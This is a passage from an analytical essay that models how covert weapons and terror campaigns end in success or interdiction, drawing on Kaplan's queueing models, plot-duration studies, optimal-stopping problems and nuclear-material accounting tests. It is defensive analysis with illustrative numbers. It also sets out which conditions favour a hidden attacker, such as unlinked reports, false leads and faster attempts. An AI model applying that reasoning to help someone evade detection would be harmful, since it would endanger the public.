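The same applies when the actors are all alike but the analyst is unsure what *d* is. An analyst who thinks 1% and 20% are equally likely should calculate the chance of success for each and average the results, which gives 64%. Averaging the two values of *d* first understates the chance of success.

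Differences in *p* have the opposite effect and lower the average chance of success. Let *d* be 5% for everyone, and let half the actors have a *p* of 2% and half a *p* of 18%. The average chance of success is 55%, compared with 69% if everyone had the mean *p* of 10%. The skilled actors gain only 12 percentage points over that 69%, because success is already likely at the mean, while the unskilled actors lose 40.

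Language models are a harmless example of varying *p*. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) studied models that make repeated attempts at problems in programming, mathematics and other subjects. The share of problems still unsolved typically falls much more slowly than it would if every problem had the same *p*, because the models soon solve the easy problems and the hard ones remain. Meir and colleagues point out that a problem the model has failed to solve several times is probably hard.

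### Who is left after many failures

If all actors were identical, an actor who had failed ten times without being caught would have the same 69% chance of eventual success as on the first day, so a defender could not use past failures to predict success. This no longer holds when some actors are easier to detect than others, because those actors tend to be caught first. The table follows 1,000 campaigns, half with a *d* of 1% and half with a *d* of 20%, all with a *p* of 10%.

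| Failures so far | Still going, *d* = 1% | Still going, *d* = 20% | Average *d* of those still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 281 | 97 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 158 | 19 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 1.3% |

Both kinds of actor succeed at the same rate, so the whole shift comes from interdiction. After ten failures, nine in ten of the remaining actors are hard to detect, and the average chance of eventual success has risen from 64% to 86%.

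Medical statisticians know this effect well. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes an imaginary trial in which half the patients have five times the death rate of the other half. Of 500 patients in the control group, 173 are alive after five units of time, and only 21 of those belong to the high-risk half. The group's death rate falls steadily even though no patient's risk has changed.

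Such a fall is easy to misread. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Prisoners may reform over time, or some may have reformed from the start while the others soon went back to crime. Similarly, if interdiction became rarer in long campaigns, an analyst might wrongly conclude that actors learn to hide or that investigators lose interest.

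Vaupel and Yashin also show that a treatment that helps only frail patients will seem to wear off, because the frail die sooner and eventually only robust people remain in both the treated and untreated groups. Similarly, a new reporting scheme that exposed only conspicuous actors would seem to stop working in long campaigns, even if it still worked just as well on them.

A long run of failures can also be a sign of a less dangerous actor. If actors differ in *p* rather than *d*, the skilled ones succeed and leave, and those still trying are mostly unskilled. In the earlier example with a *p* of 2% or 18%, the average chance of eventual success falls from 55% at the start to 37% after ten failures. A defender who discovers an actor after ten failures can't tell from that number alone whether the actor is good at avoiding detection or just unskilled at developing the weapon.

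More skilled actors may also be better at avoiding detection, in which case the actors whom authorities catch are a poor guide to those who succeed. Suppose half the actors have a *p* of 18% and a *d* of 1%, and the other half have a *p* of 2% and a *d* of 20%. The weaker half would account for 95% of the actors caught, and the stronger half for 91% of those who succeed.

Bunn (2006) notes in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* that none of the known cases of stolen bomb material seems to have involved a real buyer, which suggests that sellers and buyers have trouble finding each other. But competent thieves with good connections may be the ones nobody catches, which would bias this evidence. Bunn still thinks the difficulty is real, provided that the bias is modest.

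The paper *Who Should We Fear More* reaches a similar conclusion by modeling biological risk as a chain of steps. Weak actors far outnumber powerful ones in the model, but a successful release is most likely to come from a powerful actor because weak actors seldom get through every step. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

A small improvement in detecting well-hidden actors can reduce average success more than a large improvement in detecting conspicuous ones. In the population where *d* is 1% or 20%, raising the lower figure to 5% cuts average success from 64% to 52%. Raising the higher figure to 40% cuts it only to 57%, although the increase in *d* is five times as large. The larger increase may well be easier to achieve, since conspicuous actors already leave traces that people notice.

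## Exposure that grows with time, and the limits of investigators' capacity

The formula for constant risk leaves out time. It gives an actor who completes an attempt every week the same chance of success as one who needs a year for each, because it assigns risk only to failures. Including the background hazard, *h*, gives the faster actor a better chance, because that actor spends less time exposed to it.

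### Completion and interdiction as competing risks

Statisticians call events competing risks when the first to happen rules out the others. A campaign that ends in arrest can't go on to succeed, and an arrest after an attack comes too late to prevent it. If a campaign reaches completion at a constant rate *c* and the authorities interdict it at a constant rate *h*, the chance that completion comes first is

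*c* / (*c* + *h*)

Suppose an undisturbed campaign takes a year on average, so *c* is 1, and *h* is 0.3 a year, which gives about a 26% chance of interdiction over a full year. The chance of completion is 1/1.3, or 77%. An actor who works twice as fast has a chance of 2/2.3, or 87%.

Competing risks also make it hard to learn from the cases that become public. In the first example, the campaigns that finish take about nine months on average, although an undisturbed campaign would take a year. Authorities have more time to stop the slow ones, so the successful ones are mostly fast.

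### Kaplan's model of plots and agents

A fixed *h* leaves out the limit on how many suspects investigators can follow at once. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) models this limit with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treating plots as customers and undercover agents as servers. Unlike servers in a shop, agents have to go and find their customers, so some agents can be free while plots remain undetected.

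The model has four flows:

1. Plotters start α new plots a year, which join a pool of *x* undetected plots.
2. Each undetected plot reaches completion at a rate μ, which gives μ*x* attacks a year.
3. Of *f* agents, *y* are busy and the other *f* − *y* are searching. Each searching agent finds each undetected plot at a rate δ, so together they detect δ*x*(*f* − *y*) plots a year.
4. An agent who has detected a plot stays with it until the authorities interdict it. Each busy agent's plot reaches that point at a rate ρ, which gives ρ*y* interdictions a year.

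In the long run, as many plots leave each pool as enter it:

α = μ*x* + δ*x*(*f* − *y*)

δ*x*(*f* − *y*) = ρ*y*

Kaplan's main example uses hypothetical numbers because the real ones are secret. Plotters start 100 plots a year, and an undisturbed plot takes a year on average. There are 30 agents, δ is 0.1, and interdicting a plot after detection takes three months on average, so ρ is 4. With these values, the model gives about 40 undetected plots and 15 busy agents at any time. The authorities interdict 60% of plots, and the other 40 a year end in attacks.

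Fifteen searching agents, each detecting a given plot at a rate of 0.1 a year, have a combined detection rate of 1.5 a year. The plot reaches completion at a rate of 1 a year, so the odds of interdiction are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If all 30 agents could search all the time, the odds would be 3 to 1, or 75%.

The first row of the next table is Kaplan's. The other rows are new calculations that change one number in the same two equations.

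| Case | Undetected plots | Busy agents | Interdicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's example | 40 | 15 | 60% |
| Plots take half as long | 26 | 12 | 48% |
| Twice as many plots | 112 | 22 | 44% |
| Plots take twice as long | 58 | 18 | 71% |
| Interdiction takes half as long after detection | 32 | 9 | 68% |
| Twice as many agents | 20 | 20 | 80% |

When plots take half as long, agents have less time to find each one. If 15 agents were still searching, interdiction would fall to 43%. But catching fewer plots frees three more agents to search, which raises interdiction to 48%.

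Doubling the number of plots does more damage, even though each plot takes as long as before and is no harder to recognise. About 22 agents are busy, which leaves eight to search, and the number of attacks rises from 40 a year to 112. The number of plots under investigation grows by less than half while the number of undetected plots nearly triples, so an agency that judged the threat by its caseload would badly underestimate the change.

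To keep interdiction at 60% with twice as many plots, the agency would need 50% more agents, or 45 in total, with 30 busy and 15 searching. Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016) extended the model to threats that change over time and likewise found that the best number of agents is not simply proportional to the number of undetected plots.

These results depend on the assumption that detections rise in proportion both to the number of plots and to the number of searchers. Kaplan acknowledges that other relationships are possible and that choosing between them would take detailed data. The assumption may overstate how many plots large agencies detect, because their agents may search the same places.

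"Plots" here also doesn't mean weapons campaigns, since nobody suggests there are 100 of those a year. A serious weapons campaign would benefit from crowding only if other cases occupied the same investigators who would otherwise pursue it. In that situation, anything that led many more people to start simple plots could make someone running a difficult campaign less likely to be caught, even if it gave them no technical help.

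### What false leads cost

Agents also spend time on suspects who turn out to have no plot, which they can't tell at the time. In Kaplan's extended model, each free agent starts on false leads at a rate *a*, and each agent on a false lead recognises and drops it at a rate *b*. The effect on real plots is the same as multiplying δ by *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If each free agent in the example above starts on false leads at a rate of four a year and needs three months on average to drop one, the factor is one half, and interdiction falls from 60% to 48%. Plotters working twice as fast would have the same effect, because the share of plots interdicted depends only on the ratio of δ to μ. About 36 false leads a year are enough to cause this drop, fewer than the 48 real plots that the agents still catch.

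Kaplan illustrates the model with suicide bombings in Israel between 2000 and 2007. On average 19 attacks a year succeeded, and unpublished figures from the Israeli security agency suggest that the authorities stopped another 66 a year, or 78% of the total. Kaplan assumes that there were 50 teams of agents and informants and that only one investigation in ten concerned a real plot. On these assumptions, about 37 teams are following false leads at any time, four are following real plots and nine are searching. Without false leads, the model predicts that the authorities would stop about 95% of attacks and that between four and five a year would succeed, instead of 19. This result depends heavily on the assumed one in ten, so it shows how much false leads could matter but does not estimate their actual effect in Israel.

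The evidence that false leads are common is firmer. In lecture slides also titled *Terror Queues*, Kaplan cites a US Justice Department audit of the FBI's records from July 2004 to November 2007. The FBI documented about 108,000 potential threats in that time, nearly 90 a day, and found that the overwhelming majority had nothing to do with terrorism. Most of the false leads probably took far less than three months to dismiss, but somebody had to look at each one.

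This limits what a defender can gain from better reporting. If a campaign to encourage tips brings in mostly false ones, investigators have less time to follow up the rest. Feinstein and Kaplan model the same problem inside an intelligence agency, where harmful queues form when the agency collects more information than it can analyse. The links in the chain from a trace to interdiction are therefore not independent across cases. More reports at the third link can lower the chance that any one of them leads to an investigation at the fifth.

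### Adding failed attempts to the race

Kaplan's model does not include repeated attempts. It assumes that every plot succeeds unless the authorities stop it, and that they always act in time once they detect it. The first assumption suits a shooting better than a weapon that takes many technical attempts. The second would not have held for Aum Shinrikyo, because the police knew about its purchases and soil residue for months.

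The two kinds of exposure combine easily if *p*, *d*, *h* and the attempt rate *r* all stay constant and the actor never gives up. In a year of continuous work, the actor completes *r* attempts on average. Successes then come at a rate of *rp*, and interdictions that follow a failure at a rate of *r*(1 − *p*)*d*. Interdictions from the background hazard come at a rate of *h*, whatever the actor does. The odds that a success comes first are the first rate divided by the sum of the other two. Dividing everything by *r* gives

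odds of success = *p* / [(1 − *p*)*d* + *h*/*r*]

The term *h*/*r* is the background risk per attempt. When it is zero, the formula reduces to the one for constant risk.

Suppose *p* is 10%, *d* is 5%, *h* is 0.3 a year and *r* is six attempts a year. The background risk per attempt is then 0.05, and the odds of success are 0.1 to 0.095, or a 51% chance. The table compares this actor with one who works twice as fast and one whose attempts are twice as likely to succeed.

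| Case | Success | Interdiction after a failure | Interdiction from background hazard | Average length of campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 10%, *r* = 6 | 51% | 23% | 26% | 10 months |
| Twice the speed (*r* = 12) | 59% | 26% | 15% | 6 months |
| Twice the success rate (*p* = 20%) | 69% | 14% | 17% | 7 months |

Working faster reduces only the risk from the background hazard. An actor who makes twice as many attempts a year has twice as many successes and twice as many failures, so the ratio between success and interdiction after a failure doesn't change. The share of campaigns that end after a failure rises slightly, because some campaigns that the background hazard would have ended now last long enough to fail again. The chance of success can't exceed 69% at any speed, which is the figure for constant risk with no background hazard.

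With these numbers, doubling *p* gives that same 69%. As long as *p* starts at or below 50%, doubling it helps the actor at least as much as doubling *r*, because a higher *p* means fewer attempts, and so both less time and fewer failures. The two are equally useful only when *d* is zero. For an actor with unlimited patience, an analyst should therefore expect less added risk if AI makes laboratory work twice as fast than if it doubles *p*.

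Two things can make speed more valuable than this. One is a deadline. If the same actor would give up after a year, the chance of success is 35%. Doubling the actor's speed raises it to 51%, and doubling the success rate raises it to 57%. Doubling speed then gives most of the benefit of doubling the success rate, because the actor can fit more attempts into the year.

The other is that *d* may fall, because a faster actor leaves investigators less time to act before the next attempt. But a faster actor may also prompt several reports close together, which would make them easier for an official to connect. The formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

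Investigators' capacity affects *d* and *h*. In Kaplan's example, doubling the number of plots cuts the number of searching agents from 15 to eight. If *d* and *h* both fell in the same proportion, the chance of success for the actor in the first row of the table would rise from 51% to 67%, with no change in skill or speed. Public complaints and chance encounters don't depend on undercover agents, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

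### How long real plots last

Estimating these rates requires data on how long covert efforts last. Little such data exists for weapons programmes, but researchers have measured ordinary terrorist plots. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) covers 35 plots that ended between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011. Arrests ended 28 of them, and seven reached an attempted or completed attack. The estimated mean duration is 270 days, and 95% of plots last between 33 and 750 days.

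Nobody can say exactly when a plot begins, so Kaplan used court papers and press reports to find the earliest likely start date and a date by which the plot had certainly begun. For the plot against Fort Dix, these were 3 January 2006, when the men trained with firearms, and 11 August 2006, when one of them scouted the base with a cooperating witness. Kaplan found such dates for 30 of the plots and treated every start date between the two as equally likely. The estimate also corrects for the study's exclusion of plots that ended before or after the period it covered.

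The measured length of a plot still depends on the start date chosen. Khalid Aldawsari, the student in Texas, kept a journal that indicated years of planning, but his earliest start date in the sample is less than a year before his arrest. Counting from his first idea instead of the first sign of a specific plot would have made the recorded length several times greater.

Once an informant is inside a plot, the authorities largely decide when it ends. The 270 days therefore include time when the plot was no longer secret and, in some cases, could hardly have succeeded. The investigation of a plot against synagogues in the Bronx began with an informant who posed as an agent of a Pakistani terrorist organisation and became an essential member of the group. Undercover work also exposed a plan to bomb a skyscraper in Dallas.

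The mean of 0.74 years understates how long an undisturbed plot would take, because arrests cut most of the plots short. If completion and arrest each happened at a constant rate, and a fifth of plots reached an attack, the rates would be about 0.27 a year for completion and 1.1 a year for arrest. Undisturbed plots would then take nearly four years on average. This calculation is rough, and some of the plots that informants joined might never have reached an attack, but it shows how far the observed duration can be from the undisturbed duration required for the queue model.

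The assumption of constant rates is also doubtful. Kaplan found that a pattern with two stages, such as choosing a target and then arranging the attack, fits the data significantly better than the single constant rate in the 2010 model. Few two-stage plots end in their first weeks. If completion follows this pattern, with the same one-year mean as in the earlier example and 15 agents always searching, the share of plots interdicted rises from 60% to 67%. The distribution of plot durations makes no difference if the chance of detection at any moment is proportional to the chance of attack, a case used in *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots* (Kaplan, 2013). If detection is always one and a half times as likely as an attack, 60% of plots are interdicted however long they last.

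#### Plots that ended by themselves

Kaplan left out plots that fizzled out and groups that talked or trained but never had a specific enough plan. The slides call some of these "campfire plots". Excluding them makes sense for a count of serious threats, but it removes every case of abandonment. A background hazard of 1.1 a year estimated from these data would be too high, because the sample includes only plots that reached an arrest or an attack.

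Hegghammer and Ketchley, in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, use the term "plot attrition" for the derailing of plots, whether by the police or for other reasons. Attrition can be large even when plots that fizzled out are excluded. According to *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), which covers both foiled plots and launched attacks, counting only attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadi attack activity in Western Europe.

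Kaplan also used the durations to estimate how many plots are active at once. Multiplying the number of plots per year by their mean length gives about 2.6, or roughly three in the United States at any time. By comparison, the slides cite an FBI figure of 2,398 special agents working on terrorism, up from 1,351 before the 2001 attacks. Real jihadi plots alone can't have kept that many people busy, so if American investigators were short of time, the more likely reason is other cases and false leads. According to the slides, the low number could mean either that the country spends too much on counterterrorism or that this spending is why there are so few plots, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

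#### Newer data on duration

*Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, by Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, covers a longer period, from 1980 to October 2016, and terrorists of several ideologies. For about 270 incidents with usable dates, the mean planning time was 310 days, close to Kaplan's figure, but the median was only 108. A few very long cases pull the mean up, and the typical plot was much shorter. 44% of preparatory acts took place in the last month before the incident or its planned date.

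If exposure grew mainly with time, quicker plots should fail less often. Plots inspired by Islamic State were much quicker than those inspired by al-Qaeda, but about 75% of each group failed. None of the Islamic State plots took more than 285 days, compared with 38% of the al-Qaeda plots. The Islamic State plots involved at least as much preparation, with six or more recorded acts in 62% of them, compared with 56% of the al-Qaeda plots. We would expect this pattern if the risk came mostly from the acts rather than the time between them. But the Islamic State plots all date from 2013 or later, when investigators may also have been quicker, and a higher background risk of being caught each day could have cancelled out the benefit of speed.

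The same database suggests that the hazard did rise. *The Longevity of American Terrorists*, by Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, measures the time from a person's first known preparatory act to arrest, which averaged 32 months among 346 people, with a median of 16. The mean was 2,230 days for people who began under the restrictive rules for FBI investigations of the late 1970s and 142 days for those who began under the much broader rules of the late 2000s. Part of this fall is an artifact of the sample. The study includes only people the authorities had already caught, with cases up to 2015, so someone who began in 2012 could be included only if arrested quickly. The groups involved also changed. Even so, the mean had already halved between the 1970s rules and those of 1983, which the 2015 cut-off can hardly explain.

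Frequent contact with the authorities does not guarantee that an attack will be stopped. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 people in Europe and North America who planned attacks alone. Their preparations mostly began months or even years ahead. Almost half had some contact with the authorities during that time, often over unrelated matters, and 27% were already suspected of involvement in terrorism. Yet 74% of the 55 went on to carry out an attack, though some of those attacks failed. The study used cases with plenty of published detail, which probably favours attacks over quiet arrests, so the 74% can't be used to estimate how often people who plan attacks alone carry them out.

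*The Longevity of American Terrorists* also offers some evidence about the number of acts, as opposed to the passage of time. People who held more meetings and carried out more preparatory acts per incident tended to be arrested sooner. Each act may have given someone another chance to notice. Alternatively, investigators who were already watching a suspect may have recorded more of what that suspect did, in which case the long lists of acts would result from detection rather than cause it.

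## How accumulating evidence limits the number of attempts

In most of the calculations so far, the actor either keeps trying indefinitely or stops at a limit set from outside, such as five attempts or one year. Actors also choose when to stop, and fear of arrest is one reason to stop. To include that fear, an analyst needs a rule that converts it into a number of attempts.

### A budget based on total risk

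The simplest rule assumes that the actor will tolerate a certain total risk of interdiction, *D*. If every attempt fails, exposure after *n* failures is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *n* gives the attempt budget:

*n* = ln(1 − *D*) / ln(1 − *d*)

The analyst rounds the result down to a whole number. The table shows how many failures an actor can tolerate for some illustrative values.

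| Total risk the actor tolerates (*D*) | *d* = 1% | *d* = 5% | *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 68 | 13 | 6 |
| 80% | 160 | 31 | 15 |

Halving *d*, the chance of being caught on each attempt, roughly doubles the number of attempts an actor can make within a given overall risk of being caught. More attempts raise the chance of success. If *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 10% and *d* is 5%, an actor who stops after four attempts has a 32% chance of succeeding, one who stops after 13 has a 60% chance, and one who never stops has a 69% chance.

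The formula assumes that every attempt fails, so it overstates the risk to an actor who might succeed. Of the actors with a limit of 13 attempts, 60% succeed, 13% give up, and authorities interdict 27%, compared with the 50% that the formula gives. If these actors kept trying until they succeeded or were caught, authorities would interdict 31%. An actor who would accept a 50% chance of interdiction over the whole campaign therefore has no reason to limit the number of attempts.

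### Why past risk is no reason to stop

The girl baking in secret also illustrates a deeper flaw in the rule. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she gains 100 points from a finished cake, loses 100 if she is caught, and uses 2 points' worth of ingredients on each cake. If *p* is 10%, one more cake brings her an expected 10 points. She subtracts 2 for ingredients and 4.5 for the risk of being caught, because 90% of her cakes burn and 5% of burnt cakes bring her father in. That leaves an expected gain of 3.5 points, so the cake is worth baking.

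After twelve burnt cakes, the calculation is the same, so the thirteenth cake is worth baking if the first was. If she had known at the start that the first twelve would burn, she would have put her chance of getting caught by now at 46%. But her father hasn't caught her, and stopping now would not undo the risk she has already run.

The general argument uses a value equation. Let *B* be the value of success to the actor, *L* the loss from interdiction and *k* the cost of an attempt, and count quitting as zero. The value of being free to make another attempt is

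*V* = max{0, *pB* − *k* − (1 − *p*)*dL* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*V*}

The actor can quit and get zero, or make an attempt. The attempt may succeed, it may fail and lead to interdiction, or it may fail and leave the actor where he started, with the same *V* as before. Write *g* for the expected gain from a single attempt, *pB* − *k* − (1 − *p*)*dL*, and *s* for the chance that the campaign continues, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If going on is worthwhile, then *V* = *g* + *sV*, which gives

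*V* = *g* / (1 − *s*)

This is positive only if *g* is positive. The value of *g* doesn't depend on how many attempts have already failed, so the actor either makes no attempts or keeps trying after every failure. A greater fear of arrest makes *L* larger, which may prevent the first attempt, but it can't by itself explain why someone would stop after the fifth.

### What makes an actor stop

An actor who weighs costs and benefits in this way will stop only if something changes during the campaign.

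The risk *d* may rise with each failure. With the girl's stakes, another cake is worth baking as long as *d* is below about 8.9%, so if *d* starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, she stops after four cakes. She can decide this by looking only one cake ahead and comparing "stop now" with "try once more and then stop". In general, this comparison can lead people to quit too early, because an unattractive next attempt may make later ones attractive. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of a textbook on optimal stopping, explains that the comparison gives the best decision in problems of this kind if, once another try stops being worthwhile, it can never become worthwhile again. A steadily rising *d* meets this condition.

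A shortage of resources may limit the number of attempts. If the girl has eggs for five cakes, she can bake at most five, whatever the risk. She will also stop if eggs become too expensive. At a constant *d* of 5%, she stops when the ingredients for a cake cost more than 5.5 points.

The actor may also lose faith in the method. In one of the textbook's exercises, a person searches a box for an object that may not be there. Each search has a cost and may miss the object even if it is there. The searcher should stop once the chance of finding it on the next search is too low to justify the cost. Similarly, suppose the girl thinks there is a 50% chance that her recipe can't work at all, and that if it can, each cake has a 20% chance of coming out well. Her first cake then has the same 10% chance as before. Each burnt cake makes it more likely that the recipe can't work, and after four of them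 she puts the next cake's chance at 5.8%. With her stakes she needs at least 6.7%, so she gives up.

This has the opposite effect to learning, which raises *p* after a failure. Early failures may teach an actor a lot, but a long run of similar ones suggests that the approach is hopeless. Someone who knows why an attempt failed has less reason to doubt the approach than someone who knows only that the attempt failed.

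Finally, an actor may set a limit in advance. A leader might do this because he expects his followers to talk themselves into one more try. The formula with *D* describes such a limit well, but an analyst can't count on the actor to keep to it. If nothing else has changed when the actor reaches the limit, the next attempt looks as attractive as the last one did.

#### The burglar problem

Stopping also makes sense for someone who has more to lose as time goes on. The standard example is the burglar problem. A burglar who gets caught loses everything he has stolen so far, and each night he decides whether to retire or burgle another house. With a chance *d* of getting caught each time and a mean haul of μ, *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that he should retire once his loot reaches

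μ(1 − *d*) / *d*

At that point, the expected gain from one more burglary no longer exceeds the expected loss of what he already has. If *d* is 5%, he should retire once his loot equals 19 average hauls. His loot shrinks only if he gets caught, so once retiring is the better choice, it remains so.

The proof needs an extra step because the burglar has no deadline for retiring. *burglar problem* (2016), a university course note, adds this step by considering a better-off burglar who gets a large bonus if he lasts beyond a certain number of days. Even he gains almost nothing from the bonus if it is far enough away, because he is very unlikely to last that long. The rule for a burglar with a deadline therefore also applies to one without.

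If every haul is the same size and *d* is 5%, the burglar plans 19 burglaries and has a 38% chance of reaching retirement. If *d* is 1%, he plans 99 and has a 37% chance. The total risk barely changes because he commits more burglaries when each one is safer. So the *D* an actor accepts may result from the stakes rather than from a decision he makes beforehand.

Burglary differs from weapons development because a burglar can retire and keep what he has stolen, which gives him a reason to stop before he is caught. An actor whose attempts to develop a weapon have all failed has no gains to keep. Partial progress is worth little to someone who quits, and it usually makes continuing more attractive because fewer steps remain.

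*The burglar problem with multiple options* (Chen and Ross, 2014) also lets the burglar choose among types of burglary, each with its own chance of success and range of rewards. Weapons developers have similar choices. Aum Shinrikyo gave up its biological campaign and made a chemical weapon, so a group that has used up its attempts at one type of weapon may still be able to attempt another.

### When authorities keep a record of failures

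Rising risk is the reason to stop that authorities can influence most directly. If *d* were constant, the police would treat the tenth complaint about a building the same as the first, as if nobody kept a record. In practice, an official who would ignore one odd report may act on the third about the same person.

Suppose that each failure has a 20% chance of leaving a trace that reaches the authorities, and that they act as soon as they have linked three traces. This takes 15 failures on average. A constant *d* of one in 15, or 6.7%, gives the same average. The table compares the two cases for an actor whose attempts all fail.

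| Failures so far | Not yet interdicted, three linked traces needed | Not yet interdicted, constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 71% |
| 10 | 68% | 50% |
| 20 | 21% | 25% |

If interdiction requires three traces, the first two failures carry no risk of it. For an actor who reaches that point without being interdicted and doesn't know how many traces there are, the risk is 3% at the fifth failure, 8% at the tenth and 13% at the twentieth. The risk approaches 20% in a very long campaign, because by then the authorities almost certainly have two traces and need only one more. After about 17 failures, the actor is less likely to still be free than under a constant risk.

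This rising risk limits the number of attempts. If the girl's father also waited for a third sign, and she knew this but couldn't tell how many he had noticed, she would bake ten cakes and stop. The textbook chapter has a similar problem about a machine that breaks down when its accumulated damage passes a threshold. The machine's owner can see the damage and knows the threshold, whereas a weapons developer usually doesn't know what evidence the police have on file or how much they need.

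#### What linking reports is worth

An actor who never gives up can succeed before leaving a third trace. Failures that leave no trace don't affect the probability of this, so the calculation can leave them out. If *p* is 10%, then of every 100 attempts, 10 succeed and 18 fail and leave a trace. Among these 28 attempts, the probability of a trace is 18/28, or 64%. The authorities catch the actor only if three traces come before a success, which has a probability of 0.64³, or about 27%. The actor succeeds in the other 73% of cases.

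A constant *d* with the same average of 15 failures gives a 62.5% chance of success. Replacing the rising risk with its average would therefore underestimate this actor's chance of success by about 11 percentage points. Most successes come early in a campaign, when the authorities still have too little evidence to act on.

If one trace were enough, the actor's chance would drop to 36%. But authorities who act on a single trace would also investigate many innocent people. Suppose 100,000 people do harmless work that occasionally looks suspicious, and each leaves one trace per century on average. Suppose also that the authorities link only traces from the same calendar year, and that the actor's whole campaign falls within one. The last column of the table shows how many of these 100,000 people the authorities would investigate.

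| Linked traces needed | Actor's chance of success | Innocent people investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | About 1,000 a year |
| 2 | 59% | About 5 a year |
| 3 | 73% | About one every 60 years |

In this example, acting on the second trace takes far fewer resources than acting on the first, and still lowers the actor's chance of success by 14 percentage points compared with waiting for a third. A thousand false leads a year would also keep investigators from looking for real campaigns. The figures probably understate how often innocent people leave two or three traces, because some people and businesses repeatedly attract complaints for harmless reasons.

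This analysis assumes that someone puts the traces together. If half of them are lost, the actor's chance of success rises from 73% to 89%. If each trace instead reaches one of two agencies at random, and each agency shares nothing and acts only after receiving three traces, the chance is 83%. In both cases, people notice and report just as much as before. Aum Shinrikyo left traces of this kind with several police forces over several years.

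Authorities can therefore lower the actor's chance of success without any new source of reports. If the two agencies merge their files, that chance falls by ten percentage points, and if they also agree to act on two traces, it falls by another 14. The size of these gains depends on the made-up 20% chance that a failure leaves a trace. If failures almost never left one, the gains would be small because the agencies would have little to link.

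### Adding up small losses in nuclear safeguards

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem in nuclear safeguards, the checks meant to ensure that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA, the international agency that runs these checks, distinguishes in its glossary between abrupt diversion, in which a country takes the material all at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over time. A small loss on its own looks like a measurement error, much as a single trace looks like an accident.

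Inspectors use a material balance to look for losses. They take what went into a plant over a period, then subtract what came out and any increase in what is still there. The remainder is the material unaccounted for. It should be zero but almost never is, because every measurement has some error.

A statistical manual from the IAEA (1982) describes how inspectors can judge whether the remainder is too large. They divide it by the standard deviation expected from measurement errors alone. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they treat any result above 1.645 as significant. A single balance is often inconclusive. The manual describes cases in which the errors are so large that the plausible range for the true loss includes both zero and the full amount that worries inspectors.

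Avenhaus and Jaech found that checking more often does not necessarily help to detect a loss of material. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a safeguards software tool, summarises their result. For a fixed rate of false alarms and a loss spread over a period in an unknown pattern, the test most likely to detect the loss uses only the total for the whole period. If the goal is to detect a loss within three months, monthly balances do not raise the probability of doing so.

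Testing a plant's total balance for the year can detect a steady loss much more often than testing each month separately. Suppose a plant loses half a unit of material a month for a year, and each monthly balance has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The losses add up to six units, but the errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum is only about 3.5 units. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, a test on the yearly total detects the loss 53% of the time. Twelve separate monthly tests with the same overall chance of a false alarm detect it only 18% of the time.

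In a real plant, the stock at the end of one month is also the stock at the start of the next. If an error in measuring that stock makes one month's balance too high, it makes the next month's too low by the same amount. The intermediate stock measurements therefore cancel when inspectors add the months together.

Avenhaus and Jaech found the same for dividing a plant into smaller accounting areas. This doesn't raise the chance of detecting a loss spread across the areas and may lower it, though it does help inspectors locate a loss. Sandia National Laboratories notes that later work reached the same conclusion for systematic errors, which repeat from one measurement to the next. The two agencies that don't share their files are like two accounting areas whose balances are never combined.

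The result does not apply to abrupt losses. If all six units disappeared in one month, the monthly test would almost certainly detect the loss straight away, while the yearly test would come later and still have only a 53% chance of detecting it.

#### Tests that run continuously

In *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences*, Avenhaus (1984) states inspectors' aims as a high probability of detecting losses and a short expected time to detection. But according to *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely, so statisticians have to compare procedures numerically for particular patterns of loss.

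Sequential tests are a compromise in which inspectors update a running record after every balance and can raise an alarm at any point. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compared several of these tests by their expected time to detect a loss and their chance of detecting an abrupt one. The sequential probability ratio test tracks how much better the data fit a loss than no loss, and ends when the evidence is strong enough either way. Page's test keeps a running total of unexplained losses. Each month the inspector adds the latest figure minus a small allowance for error, and resets the total to zero if it would turn negative. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

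In the example of half a unit a month, suppose inspectors accept one false alarm every 20 years on average. With an allowance of a quarter of a unit, Page's test takes about 21 months on average to detect the loss. Testing each month separately takes about 61 months, and repeating the yearly test until it detects the loss takes about 22. Page's test is therefore about as fast as the yearly test here, and it can also react to a sudden loss in the middle of a year.

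In *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, Burr and Hamada (2013) compared a cumulative test done once a year with more frequent tests, over periods of one and two years. They also allowed for uncertainty about the size of the measurement errors, which inspectors have to estimate.

Police have a harder task than inspectors, who know which plant they are checking, measure the same quantity every month and have a good idea of the usual errors. A complaint about a smell and a report of an odd purchase have no common unit, and nobody may know that they concern the same person. The theory supports adding weak evidence together once an official has linked it, but it doesn't show which reports belong together. The closest equivalent of the "three linked traces" rule is a cumulative test with a threshold, and someone still has to gather the linked reports into one file.

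### How perceived risk limits attempts

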